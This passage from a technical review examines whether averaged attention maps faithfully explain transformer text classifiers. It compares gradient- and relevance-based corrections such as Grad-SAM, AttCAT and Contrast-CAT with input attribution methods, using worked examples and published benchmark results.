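In the recurrent classifier, the other measures largely agreed with each other but not with attention. In DistilBERT, even two versions of SHAP hardly agreed, so a low correlation between attention and any of these measures can't show that attention is wrong. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging attention by its correlation with other measures.

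They also found that τ can be misleading. In one sentence, almost all the measures highlighted the word "technically", but they ranked the other words differently, so the average τ between all the measures was only .01.

The finding that shuffling the weights hardly matters does not transfer directly to transformers either. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that changing the attention weights made a significant difference in transformers and in tasks with two texts, but not in recurrent classifiers of single texts. A recurrent network combines the words before its attention layer, whereas a transformer can move information between positions only through attention. Naim and Asher argue that without attention, a transformer would perform no better than its feed-forward blocks alone.

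This shows that attention weights matter collectively, across all layers. An attention map usually shows only the [CLS] weights of the last layer, and by then eleven earlier layers have already mixed the vectors. As in the recurrent classifier, many positions may then carry the same signal, and the final weights may make little difference.

The type of attention may also matter. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how much information the vectors at each attention rank contained about the output. In a recurrent classifier, when a small network computed the weights, as in early translation models, the vectors with the most attention were also the most informative. The match was weaker for scaled dot products, which transformers use. Jain and Wallace had found similar results for both types,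 but they compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out. Wen and colleagues also found that when two weights were close together, the vector with the higher weight was not reliably the more informative one.

When attention weights are averaged over heads, different weights can produce exactly the same averaged map but opposite verdicts. A single attention layer doesn't have this problem. The table again uses "charming but dull" in the two-head classifier. As before, *u* is +1 for "charming" in both heads, −1 for "dull" in head 1, −6 for "dull" in head 2, and 0 for everything else.

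| | [CLS] | charming | but | dull | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, original | .05 | .60 | .05 | .10 | .20 |
| Head 2, original | .05 | .10 | .05 | .30 | .50 |
| Head 1, altered | .01 | .60 | .01 | .36 | .02 |
| Head 2, altered | .09 | .10 | .09 | .04 | .68 |
| Average in both cases | .05 | .35 | .05 | .20 | .35 |

With the original weights, the output is −.60 and the verdict is negative. The altered weights shift most of the attention on "dull" from head 2, where the word strongly affects the output, to head 1. The output becomes +.05 and the verdict is positive, but no colour on the averaged map changes. Separate maps for each head would show the difference.

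Lopardo and colleagues find no definitive theoretical support for either side of the dispute for transformers, and Chaszczewicz concludes that the conflicting evaluations leave users without guarantees for a new task. According to Bibal and colleagues, Grimsley and colleagues (2020) think that experiments of this kind cannot settle the dispute, because nobody can isolate the link between attention and output from the rest of the model.

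A developer can still run the uniform-weights check on a particular classifier. Kovaleva and colleagues gave all tokens equal weight in single BERT heads and whole layers. Doing the same for the [CLS] row of the last layer, in all heads at once, tests the weights that a typical map displays. This takes one extra run per text and no retraining. If the verdicts stay the same, the classifier did not need the differences in weight that the map shows as colour. If many verdicts change, the weights matter, but the developer would still need signed contributions or leave-one-out to find out which words supported each verdict.

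## Can gradients or other signals correct the scores?

An averaged attention score doesn't account for how the output responds to changes in each attention weight. The gradient of the output with respect to a weight measures this response, and one backward pass through the classifier computes it for all the weights. The simplest correction multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, then adds up the results across heads.

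The table shows this calculation for "charming but dull" in the one-layer classifier. The classifier's output is the mean of its two heads' outputs, so each gradient is half of the token's *u*, the output the head would produce if all of its attention were on that token.

| | charming | dull |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, head 1 | .60 | .10 |
| Gradient, head 1 | +.5 | −.5 |
| Product, head 1 | +.30 | −.05 |
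| Attention weight, head 2 | .10 | .30 |
| Gradient, head 2 | +.5 | −3 |
| Product, head 2 | +.05 | −.90 |
| Sum over heads | +.35 | −.95 |

The sums, +.35 and −.95, are the exact contributions of the two words and add up to the output of −.60. Averaging the weights and the gradients over the heads before multiplying them would give "dull" the wrong score.

### Why the correction is approximate in deep classifiers

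The product is exact here because the output is linear in the attention weights. In a deep classifier, the same calculation gives only a first-order Taylor approximation, which Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, write for one head as

$$f \approx \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}$$

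The approximation relies on the output changing linearly between zero attention and the actual weights. It can be wrong if, for example, a later layer squares what a head passes on. A token with a weight of .5 and a *u* of 2 then passes on 1, and the output is 1. The gradient with respect to the weight is 4, so the weight times the gradient is 2, twice the actual output.

Gradients can also understate a word's importance. In the earlier example of a feed-forward block, "good" adds +2 and "not" adds −3, and the block sets the negative total to zero. Small changes in attention don't change that result, so the gradient is zero and both words score zero. Yet removing "not" would raise the result to 2.

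In a model with several layers, a product in a later layer belongs to a position whose vector already mixes information from several words. Each layer also has its own set of products, so a method needs a rule for combining them across layers. The main methods differ in this rule and in how they treat negative products.

### Grad-SAM

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, average the products over everything: all *L* layers, all *K* heads and all *n* positions that attend to the token. The score of token *t* for class *c* is

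$$s_t = \frac{1}{LKn}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{jt}^{(l,h)}\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial \alpha_{jt}^{(l,h)}}\right)$$

where $f_c$ is the logit of the class. A weight counts only if more attention would raise this logit. Grad-SAM never ranks the special tokens.

Barkan and colleagues set negative gradients to zero because they found that many near-zero weights with negative gradients, added together, outweighed the few large weights with positive gradients. To test this choice, they kept only the top 20% of tokens in news texts, or 30% in IMDb film reviews, masked the rest and measured how well BERT still classified the texts. The F1 scores were .921 for news and .949 for reviews with negative gradients set to zero, compared with .778 and .743 when they were kept.

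The gain over attention alone was much smaller. Tokens chosen by [CLS] attention gave F1 scores of .911 and .941. When Barkan and colleagues masked the top 20% of tokens instead, Grad-SAM lowered accuracy more than [CLS] attention did on short film reviews (by 19.5 points against 16.5) but less on news texts (14.0 against 17.7). For the news texts, Grad-SAM also explained the correct label instead of the predicted one, so on a misclassified text it would highlight words for a label that the classifier did not predict.

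Dropping the negative products in "charming but dull" leaves a score only for the word that supports the class being explained. For the positive class, "charming" keeps its .35 and "dull" gets 0. For the negative class, every gradient changes sign, so "dull" gets .95 and "charming" gets 0. A developer needs both sets of scores to see that the words have opposite effects on the prediction.

The rule can also give a word the wrong sign, because it applies to each head before averaging. If a word contributes +.50 in one head and −.60 in another, its total effect is −.10, but Grad-SAM counts only the +.50 and shows the word as support.

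### The relevance methods of Chefer and colleagues

Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021), replace the attention weight in the product with a quantity called relevance. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that starts at the output and hands the score back from layer to layer. Each layer divides the relevance of its outputs among its inputs:

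$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\, R_i$$

Here $x_j$ is an input of the layer, $w_{ji}$ is the weight that connects it to output *i*, and $R_i$ is the relevance of that output. The sums include only positive products $x_j w_{ji}$. If three inputs add 3, 1 and −2 to an output with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

In transformers, dividing relevance in proportion to each input's contribution can produce very large values. For example, if a residual connection adds 101 and −100 to make 1, and that sum has a relevance of 1, the two parts get relevances of 101 and −100. Such values can grow without limit over many layers, so Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevances at each step to keep their total at 1.

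The whole method has four steps:

1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and pass it back through all layers, so that every attention weight receives a relevance.
2. Multiply each weight's relevance by its gradient and set negative products to zero.
3. Average the products over the heads in each layer and add the identity matrix *I* for the residual connection:

   $$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h=1}^{K} \max\!\left(0,\ \nabla A^{(l,h)} \odot R^{(l,h)}\right)$$

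4. Multiply these matrices across the layers, as in rollout, and take the [CLS] row.

The symbol ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication. The method still averages over the heads, but a head whose weights do not affect the class adds almost nothing to the average. Unlike rollout, the method gives different results for different classes.

The gradient and relevance seem to matter more than the product over layers. In a test on images, Chefer and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured the remaining accuracy, so lower is better. The full method scored 17.0, a version using only the last layer scored 18.0, and raw attention from that layer scored 24.0. On film reviews, the method matched the annotators' rationales better than raw attention and rollout did, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

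Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, then dropped the relevance step and went back to the attention weight. They warn that a simple average across heads distorts the maps, because heads differ in importance. For a text classifier, the method starts with *R* = *I* and updates it at every layer:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R, \qquad \bar{A} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h=1}^{K}\max\!\left(0,\ \nabla A^{(h)} \odot A^{(h)}\right)$$

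Since $R + \bar{A}R = (I + \bar{A})R$, this is the same product over layers as before. It uses the same attention-gradient products as Grad-SAM but multiplies across layers instead of averaging. It is also easier to program, because it needs only an ordinary backward pass.

Sarpong and Commey name relevance propagation and rollout as the two standard methods for transformers. They value relevance propagation because it keeps total relevance constant from layer to layer. The maps of Chefer and colleagues lose this property in the second step, which multiplies by the gradient and drops negative products, so the word scores do not add up to the logit.

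### AttCAT

Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT* (2022), take the gradient with respect to the vector at each position instead of the attention weight. This brings in the size of the vectors and what the residual connections carry. With $e_t^{l}$ for the vector at position *t* after layer *l*, the score is

$$s_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{h=1}^{K}\alpha_t^{(l,h)}\right)\left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial e_t^{l}} \cdot e_t^{l}\right)$$

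The first bracket is the averaged attention score, and the second gives it a sign and a size. For "I do not like this movie", which BERT labelled negative, "not" scored +.72 and "like" −.37.

The second bracket is the same for every head, so AttCAT corrects the sign of the averaged score but still averages the weights across heads. If a token counts toward the prediction in one head and against it in another, AttCAT averages their weights as if both heads used the token the same way.

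Qiang and colleagues add the scores across layers because the scores shrink with depth, and multiplying them would bring every word close to zero. They attribute the shrinking to vectors that become more alike. A simpler reason applies in the last layer, where the classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, so the gradient for every other final vector is exactly zero. In their example, all the words score 0.00 in that layer, which is the layer most attention maps display.

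### Contrast-CAT

The vector at a position also contains much that has nothing to do with the class. *Contrast-CAT* tries to remove this by subtracting a vector from a reference text to which the classifier gives a very low score for the class (below .001):

$$s_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \hat{\alpha}_t^{l}\left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial e_t^{l}} \cdot \left(e_t^{l} - r_t^{l}\right)\right)$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}_t^{l}$ is again the averaged attention and $r_t^{l}$ is the reference vector. The method stores 30 references per class and makes one map with each. For the negative review "It is very slow", the references included "Exhilarating, funny and fun." The method then removes the top words of each map one at a time and records how far the predicted probability falls. It keeps only the maps whose average fall is at least one standard deviation above the mean, and averages them to get the final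 map.

The main test used BERT and four collections of reviews, with 2,000 texts from each except SST, which is smaller. It removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and summarised how far the predicted probability fell (higher is better).

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | .424 | .412 | .386 | .335 |
| Grad-SAM | .312 | .235 | .356 | .266 |
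| Chefer and colleagues, with relevance | .461 | .473 | .432 | .458 |
| AttCAT | .527 | .470 | .461 | .644 |
| Contrast-CAT | .703 | .687 | .654 | .738 |

When the test removed the lowest-scoring tokens first, the change should have been small if the map was good. The results were .047 to .147 for Contrast-CAT and .093 to .249 for raw attention. *Contrast-CAT* also reports that its method did better than raw attention on DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2.

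These figures overstate the benefit of the contrast, because the method selects its maps with nearly the same deletion test that is later used to evaluate them. Without the selection, the method's average over the four collections falls from .696 to .556, compared with .526 for AttCAT and .389 for raw attention. The selection therefore accounts for most of the lead over AttCAT and nearly half of the lead over raw attention. Any method that produces several maps could use the same selection, as Optimus Prime does with the maps of Mylonas and colleagues.

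The results for the plain product of attention and gradient look wrong. On Amazon reviews, it scored .054 when the test removed the highest-ranked tokens first and .707 when it removed the lowest-ranked first. A useless ranking would score about the same in both directions, so this seems to be a good ranking reversed, perhaps because the code used the gradient of the error instead of the gradient of the logit.

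Reversing the ranking would swap the two numbers. The plain product would then score .707 on Amazon, .660 on Yelp, .681 on SST and .709 on IMDb, about as well as Contrast-CAT, without using references or selection. The same mistake would explain why Grad-SAM did worse than raw attention here. Until someone repeats the test, its results are weak evidence against either method.

### Attention inside Shapley values

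Eggen and colleagues compute Shapley values from attention. SHAP's payoff for a group of words is the classifier's output for that group, and they replace it with one that doesn't require running the classifier on altered texts. As in Grad-SAM, they average the positive products of attention and gradient over layers and heads, which gives a single matrix. In one version, a group's payoff is the sum of its words' entries in the [CLS] row. Two other versions use the entries between words.

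The [CLS] version doesn't need the Shapley calculation. Each word adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value is its own entry in the grid, apart from a possible scaling factor. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge this. On short film reviews, the [CLS] version did better than the other two (.209 against .176 and .172 on the measure below).

The table shows the average drop in predicted probability after masking the top-scoring tokens in texts that BERT had classified. The first row uses attention weights without gradients.

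| Method | SST | IMDb | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of [CLS] | .134 | .133 | .087 |
| Grad-SAM | .152 | .115 | .086 |
| Attention × gradient, [CLS] row | .227 | .236 | .144 |
| SHAP | .219 | .178 | .163 |

Multiplying by the gradient raised the [CLS] scores by about two thirds or more. The choice of rows also mattered. Grad-SAM, which averages over all positions, did no better than plain [CLS] attention on two of the three collections.

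The comparison with SHAP is less certain. Eggen and colleagues ranked words by the absolute value of their scores, so SHAP's list of important words included strong evidence against the predicted class. Masking such a word raises the probability of that class and lowers SHAP's result. The attention-based scores have no negative values, so their results aren't lowered in this way.

Eggen and colleagues defend attention both by its results and by arguing that an explanation should use the mechanisms known to be central to a model, a goal they call architectural faithfulness. A transformer moves information between words through attention, so an explanation of its workings should include attention even if another method predicts the output better. They concede that attention weights do not directly determine the output and that this kind of faithfulness has no accepted measure.

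This is a reasonable argument for studying how information moves through a classifier. It is a weaker argument for a map that averages 144 heads into one number per word, because the averaging discards most of the architecture the map is supposed to reflect. The argument applies equally to value vectors and feed-forward blocks, which are also central to a transformer.

### The case for input attribution

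Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question the need to repair attention. They observe that the goal in most papers in the dispute is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the explanation is usually meant for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and leave-one-out were designed for this purpose. These input attribution methods cover the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one point in it.

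They also point out that researchers often judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients. If gradients are good enough to serve as the standard, a developer could use them directly.

Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed. The gradient multiplied by the input measures saliency, which is how much the input contributed to the output. For example, if embeddings had a single entry, a word with an entry of 0.1 and a gradient of 5 would have a saliency of 0.5, and a word with an entry of 2 and a gradient of 1 would have a saliency of 2. The second word contributed more, even though the output is more sensitive to the first.

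Lopardo and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their one-layer analysis, and more recent work tends to agree. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) warns that attention-based scores, including rollout, do not directly measure the causal influence of the input words. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often consider gradient methods more faithful because these methods track the model's sensitivity to its inputs.

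Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that input attribution has its own weaknesses. Removing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is odd rather than because the word was important. Some methods give unreliable results. A list of word scores also explains a deep network only in a narrow sense, whichever method produced it. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method, but the choice matters because these methods often disagree on transformers.

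Attention's defenders can reply that Wiegreffe and Pinter claimed only that it can give one of several explanations. According to Lopardo and colleagues, Bibal and colleagues argue that attention's value depends heavily on the task and is clearer for grammar. Even Bastings and Filippova accept that attention's role is worth studying and that attention can be useful to readers with other goals. They cite Strout and colleagues (2019), who found that attention trained on human rationales helped people finish a task faster than ordinary attention did.

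There is also some evidence that attention improves other scores. Adding the averaged attention as a factor raised Contrast-CAT's average from .506 to .556 before maps were selected. For AttCAT, Qiang and colleagues report a rise from .406 to .528 on IMDb, but in the rerun in *Contrast-CAT* the score rose only from .632 to .644.

These replies support studying attention and using it as part of a score. They do not answer Bastings and Filippova's main point, because none of them shows that averaged attention alone identifies the words behind a classifier's prediction better than input attribution does.

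### What each method needs

The remaining argument for plain attention is that it needs little computation. The table compares how much each method needs for one text of *n* tokens and one class.

| Method | Computation | Shows words against the class | Treatment of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention, rollout | 1 forward pass | no | plain mean |
| Attention × gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | yes | sum of products |
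| Grad-SAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | no | mean of positive products |
| Chefer and colleagues, with relevance | 1 forward, 1 backward, 1 relevance pass | no | mean of positive products |
| Chefer and colleagues, without relevance | 1 forward, 1 backward | no | mean of positive products |
| AttCAT | 1 forward, 1 backward | yes | plain mean |
| Contrast-CAT | 1 forward, 1 backward, many removals | yes | plain mean |
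| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | yes | none needed |
| Integrated gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward per step | yes | none needed |
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 forward | yes | none needed |
| LIME, SHAP | many forward | yes | none needed |

A backward pass adds little work, and Bastings and Filippova note that modern software computes the gradient for the word embeddings with one line of code. Gradient times input can be easier to run than an attention map, because it works with fast attention code that never stores the attention weights.

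Contrast-CAT takes much more computation than its formula suggests. If the selection step removed each token in turn from a 20-token text, 30 maps would require 600 runs of the classifier, compared with 21 for leave-one-out.

Gradient methods need a new backward pass for each class the developer wants to explain. If a language model writes its label as several tokens, these methods also need a pass for each token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) states that methods such as Grad-SAM still require this token-by-token attribution.

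Limited access to a classifier can rule out some methods before computation time matters. A developer who can reach the classifier only through a web service usually receives the label and its probability, but no attention weights or gradients. The remaining options are leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP.

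## How do averaged scores fare in tests?

Researchers test word scores for faithfulness by removing words and recording how the classifier's output changes, and for plausibility by comparing the scores with the words that annotators marked. Averaged attention has often done about as well as LIME or integrated gradients, but the results depend heavily on how the test works.

### Removing words or keeping only them

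Two measures of faithfulness have become standard since *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language datasets with human rationales. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives its own predicted label for text *x*, and let *r* be the highest-scoring words. The measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words and $p(r)$ is the probability when only those words remain. If the scores are faithful, removing the top words should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only them should lower it very little. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are therefore good.

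The one-layer classifier's output for "charming but dull" was −.60, which a logistic function turns into a probability of .646 for the negative label. "Charming" ranks first by averaged attention, while "dull" ranks first by contribution. The table shows the results of testing each choice with the special tokens left in the text.

| Top word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with no other word | Sufficiency |
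|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | .755 | −.109 | .394 | .252 |
| dull | .400 | .246 | .769 | −.123 |

Both measures favour "dull". Removing "charming" makes the classifier more certain of its negative verdict, so its comprehensiveness is negative.

For longer texts, researchers usually repeat the test with different numbers of words and average the results. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses 1%, 5% and 10% and takes the absolute size of each change. Using the absolute size would give "charming" a comprehensiveness of +.109, as if the word had supported the verdict. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the change by the original probability, which would raise the score of "dull" from .246 to .38. Scores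 from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

A cut-off also ignores score differences among the chosen words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) adds "soft" versions of both measures, which disturb each token in proportion to its score instead of keeping or removing it entirely.

### Agreement with rationales

Tests of plausibility often turn the scores into a set of chosen words. Precision *P* is the share of chosen words that annotators also marked, and recall *R* is the share of marked words that the method chose. The F1 score combines them:

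$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The result depends on how many words the method may choose. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this by using the whole ranking. With $P_k$ and $R_k$ for the precision and recall of the top *k* words, a common way to compute it is

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_{k} (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Suppose annotators marked two of five words, and a map ranks them first and third. Recall rises by .5 at each of these ranks, where precision is 1 and .67, so the area is .5 × 1 + .5 × .67 = .83.

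In a long text, a random ranking gets a score roughly equal to the share of marked words, so a score that is good on one dataset may be poor on another. In the news sentences that Chen and colleagues used, annotators had marked only 6.18% of the tokens. Chen and colleagues instead report the AUROC, the chance that a marked token scores higher than an unmarked one. Random scores give an AUROC of .5 whatever the share of marked tokens.

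### Problems with the measures

Removing words makes a text unnatural, so the classifier's response to a fragment such as "superb not ending" may be a poor guide to how it classifies the full review. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) concludes that sufficiency reflects the effect of the missing context, and that a method's score is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the scores of other methods.

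Deletion also moves the remaining words closer together. In an example from Mylonas and colleagues, deleting "is" raised the attention of "metric" on "amazing" from .07 to .12. Replacing "is" with the placeholder [UNK] raised it only to .08, so they use [UNK] in their tests. They reject [MASK] because BERT learned to fill in this token during its original training and may fill in a word that fits the context. El Kacemi and colleagues use [MASK].

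The choice of what replaces hidden input can decide which method scores best. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested explanations of a transformer that classifies breast scans. They hid parts of each scan, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaged the model's remaining confidence, so a lower result was better. With black patches, six gradient-based maps scored between .346 and .358, and hiding random parts scored .355. When they instead blocked all attention to the hidden parts, the two best maps scored .336 and random hiding scored .512. Black patches had made good maps look no better than chance. Developers can block attention in BERT too, using the mask that normally hides padding.

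Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepFaith* that measures of faithfulness often conflict, so they rank methods on ten measures and average the ranks. The order of methods still varied between tasks. For a transformer that classified film reviews, integrated gradients had a better average rank than LIME (5.6 against 6.8), but LIME did better for news topics (4.5 against 5.9).

Faithfulness measures can also miss a serious fault in an explanation method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined a gradient method that strongly favoured certain words and positions when applied to classifiers that had not learned their task. The method's sufficiency score was .00, which usually indicates a faithful explanation, and several other methods had the same score. Comprehensiveness did not reveal the bias either.

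Comparing a map with human rationales tests only its plausibility, so a faithful map can score badly. Mylonas and colleagues show a hateful post in which annotators left two words unmarked, although removing those words lowered the predicted probability. A faithful map would lose points for highlighting them. Annotators also disagree. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, *Learning to Explain* reports .84 for short film reviews but only .46 for *HateXplain*.

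### The standard map against LIME and integrated gradients

Mylonas and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of averaged attention in text classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT on seven datasets, holding out 20% of each for testing. Two of the datasets contain hateful posts, two contain biomedical text, and the other three contain film reviews, short texts labeled by style, and sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other.

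Their standard map takes the mean over heads, the mean over layers and the [CLS] row. They compared it with LIME, with integrated gradients and with maps that Optimus Prime and its variants selected from the hundreds of possible combinations of heads, layers and rows. The main measure was the one that Optimus Prime uses to select maps:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v_i}{\text{rank}(i)}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens and $\text{rank}(i)$ is 1 for the token with the largest score. Here $v_i$ is the change in the predicted probability when [UNK] replaces the token, counted as positive if it fits the sign of the token's score. A score of exactly zero counts against the method if the replacement changes the probability at all.

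The table gives the results for BERT, and higher scores are better. "One fixed map" uses the combination that did best on a set of sample texts, and "best map per text" selects a combination separately for each text.

| Dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | Standard map | One fixed map | Best map per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HateXplain* | .180 | .487 | .455 | .465 | .528 |
| Other hateful posts | .483 | .515 | .422 | .444 | .543 |
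| Brain scan notes | .068 | .079 | .063 | .081 | .110 |
| Cancer abstracts | .114 | .307 | .239 | .240 | .349 |
| Film reviews | .011 | .062 | .132 | .137 | .242 |
| Writing style | .356 | .151 | .226 | .269 | .408 |
| Sentence pairs | .292 | .277 | .246 | .453 | .636 |
| Mean rank | 7.9 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

The mean ranks are out of ten entries and include three further comparisons, in which Mylonas and colleagues scored whole sentences in the datasets with long texts. Across all ten comparisons, the standard map beat LIME in six and integrated gradients in three. The ranks for DistilBERT were similar, at 7.4 for the standard map, 7.9 for LIME and 6.8 for integrated gradients. A rank of 7.7 is less poor than it sounds, because four of the ten entries were methods that choose a new map for every text.

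The standard map did this well even though it can't give negative scores, as LIME and integrated gradients can. Its scores are all positive, so it lost points for every word that counted against the predicted label.

LIME may also have been at a disadvantage on film reviews. In the timing tests, Mylonas and colleagues gave it 2,000 altered versions of each *HateXplain* post but only 200 of each film review. The reviews averaged 388 tokens, and 200 results cannot determine 388 separate coefficients. If the main test used the same setting, LIME's score of .011 on film reviews reflects a lack of samples as much as a weakness of the method.

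The best map per text performed far better than the alternatives, but Mylonas and colleagues judged it by the same measure they had used to select it. With 784 candidate maps for BERT, some will score well on a given text by luck. The ranking changed when they measured agreement with rationales, which they had not used for selection. On the five datasets with rationales, one fixed map had a mean rank of 2.4 for BERT, ahead of the best map per text (3.6), integrated gradients (5.6), the standard map (7.2) and LIME (7.4).

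The fixed map is the more useful result for a developer. It beat integrated gradients on the main measure in seven of the ten comparisons, and after the initial search it needs no more computation than the standard map. But its gain over the standard map was often tiny, such as .240 against .239 on the cancer abstracts.

Mylonas and colleagues defend their measure by showing that its scores correlate with agreement with human rationales. The average correlation for BERT was .73, compared with .66 for an older measure that removes only the top word. This is weak support, because a measure of faithfulness should not depend on human judgement, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

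### How often the mean was best

Mylonas and colleagues also counted how often each operation produced the map that agreed best with a text's rationales. The mean over heads did so for 27% of texts and multiplication for 1%. Single heads accounted for the rest, most of them for 5% to 7% of texts each and the sixth head for 10%.

The mean was the best of the 14 options by a wide margin, since each would come first for about 7% of the texts if all had equal chances. But for nearly three quarters of the texts, some single head matched the annotators better than the mean did. That isn't a reason for a developer to use a single head, because nobody knows in advance which head will fit a new text, and the best of twelve heads can beat the mean by chance.

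The [CLS] row was best for 43% of texts, the mean over layers for 36%, and the [CLS] column for 24%. These figures measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### A network that learns from rationales

*Learning to Explain* trains a small network called ExpNet on rationales. ExpNet has one hidden layer of 16 units and converts the 24 attention weights between a token and [CLS] into the probability that the token belongs to a rationale.

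The tests used HateXplain, the short film reviews of SST-2, and CoLA, a set of sentences with grammatical errors. In each test, ExpNet learned from two of these tasks and then explained a BERT classifier for the third. The table shows F1 scores for agreement with human annotators. "Averaged attention" is the mean over the heads of the last layer.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | *HateXplain* |
|---|---|---|---|
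| Random marking | .258 | .387 | .293 |
| Averaged attention | .327 | .353 | .362 |
| Rollout | .133 | .347 | .356 |
| Integrated gradients | .287 | .342 | .345 |
| LIME | .347 | .323 | .290 |
| Chefer and colleagues, without relevance | .350 | .354 | .391 |
| ExpNet | .398 | .468 | .473 |

Averaged attention beat integrated gradients on all three tasks and LIME on two. Rollout did very badly on SST-2, so following attention through all the layers made the map less plausible there.

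The CoLA column does not test how well averaged attention ranks words. Every method except ExpNet and random marking had to choose 15 tokens, and most CoLA sentences are too short for that to exclude any. Averaged attention had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of .214, so it marked essentially every word.

The figures for random marking look wrong. Random choices on CoLA should have a precision of about .214, which limits the F1 score to at most .353, but the table gives .387. An appendix lists the table's three figures for random marking, .258, .387 and .293, as the F1 score, precision and recall on SST-2 alone. Someone may have copied them into the wrong columns, so they are not a reliable baseline for judging attention on any of the tasks.

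ExpNet's lead also has several possible causes. It could choose how many words to mark, and it marked more than averaged attention did, almost three times as many on SST-2. This raised its recall there to .660, against .295 for averaged attention. Its precision was lower on both SST-2 (.285 against .364) and *HateXplain* (.466 against .541). ExpNet also clearly beat averaged attention on AUROC, which does not depend on how many words are marked, although some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and *HateXplain*.

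Unlike averaging, ExpNet learns from rationales and keeps the heads separate. *Learning to Explain* does not test a network that learns from the averaged weights, so the benefit of keeping the heads separate is unknown.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the rationales for the 5,971 training texts from SST-2 and the 2,426 from CoLA. The version of ExpNet tested on HateXplain therefore learned only from a language model's rationales, although the test used human ones.

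One result shows particularly clearly that scores can agree with human rationales without being faithful to the classifier. On *HateXplain*, a version of ExpNet that used only the attention from each token to [CLS] scored .503, higher than the full network. Almost none of these weights can affect the classifier's output, but they still helped predict which words people would mark, perhaps because they reflect general properties of the words.

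### Running times

Averaged attention is the fastest method in both studies. The table gives seconds per text, with the figures from *Learning to Explain* converted from texts per second.

| Method | Mylonas and colleagues, *HateXplain* | Mylonas and colleagues, film reviews | *Learning to Explain* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | .00004 | .009 | .052 |
| ExpNet | – | – | .072 |
| Integrated gradients | .39 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
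| LIME | 38 | 27 | 8.3 |
| Best map per text | 3.1 | 132 | – |

The figure of .00004 seconds covers only the averaging, because Mylonas and colleagues treat the attention weights as a by-product of the classification. A developer still has to run the classifier, which takes far longer. Integrated gradients takes .39 seconds, so using attention instead avoids a noticeable delay in an interactive tool but saves little time in an occasional audit.

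Selecting the best map for every text removes the speed advantage, since it took 132 seconds for a film review. LIME was faster on the long film reviews than on the short posts only because it used a tenth as many altered texts.

### Does the top word support the verdict?

Comprehensiveness averages over many words, which can hide an error about the most important one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check only the word with the largest score, $x^*$. Let $w(x^*)$ be its score and let $\Delta C$ be the fall in the predicted label's probability when the word is removed:

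$$\Delta C = p(x) - p(x \setminus x^*), \qquad \text{violation if } \; w(x^*) \cdot \Delta C < 0$$

Attention scores are always positive, so they can't show that a word counts against the classifier's prediction. An attention map therefore fails whenever removing its top-scoring word makes the classifier more confident, as happens with "charming but dull".

Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a word: deleting it, setting its attention to zero and replacing it with a mask token. The table shows the share of violations for Yelp reviews, AG News articles and questions about images.

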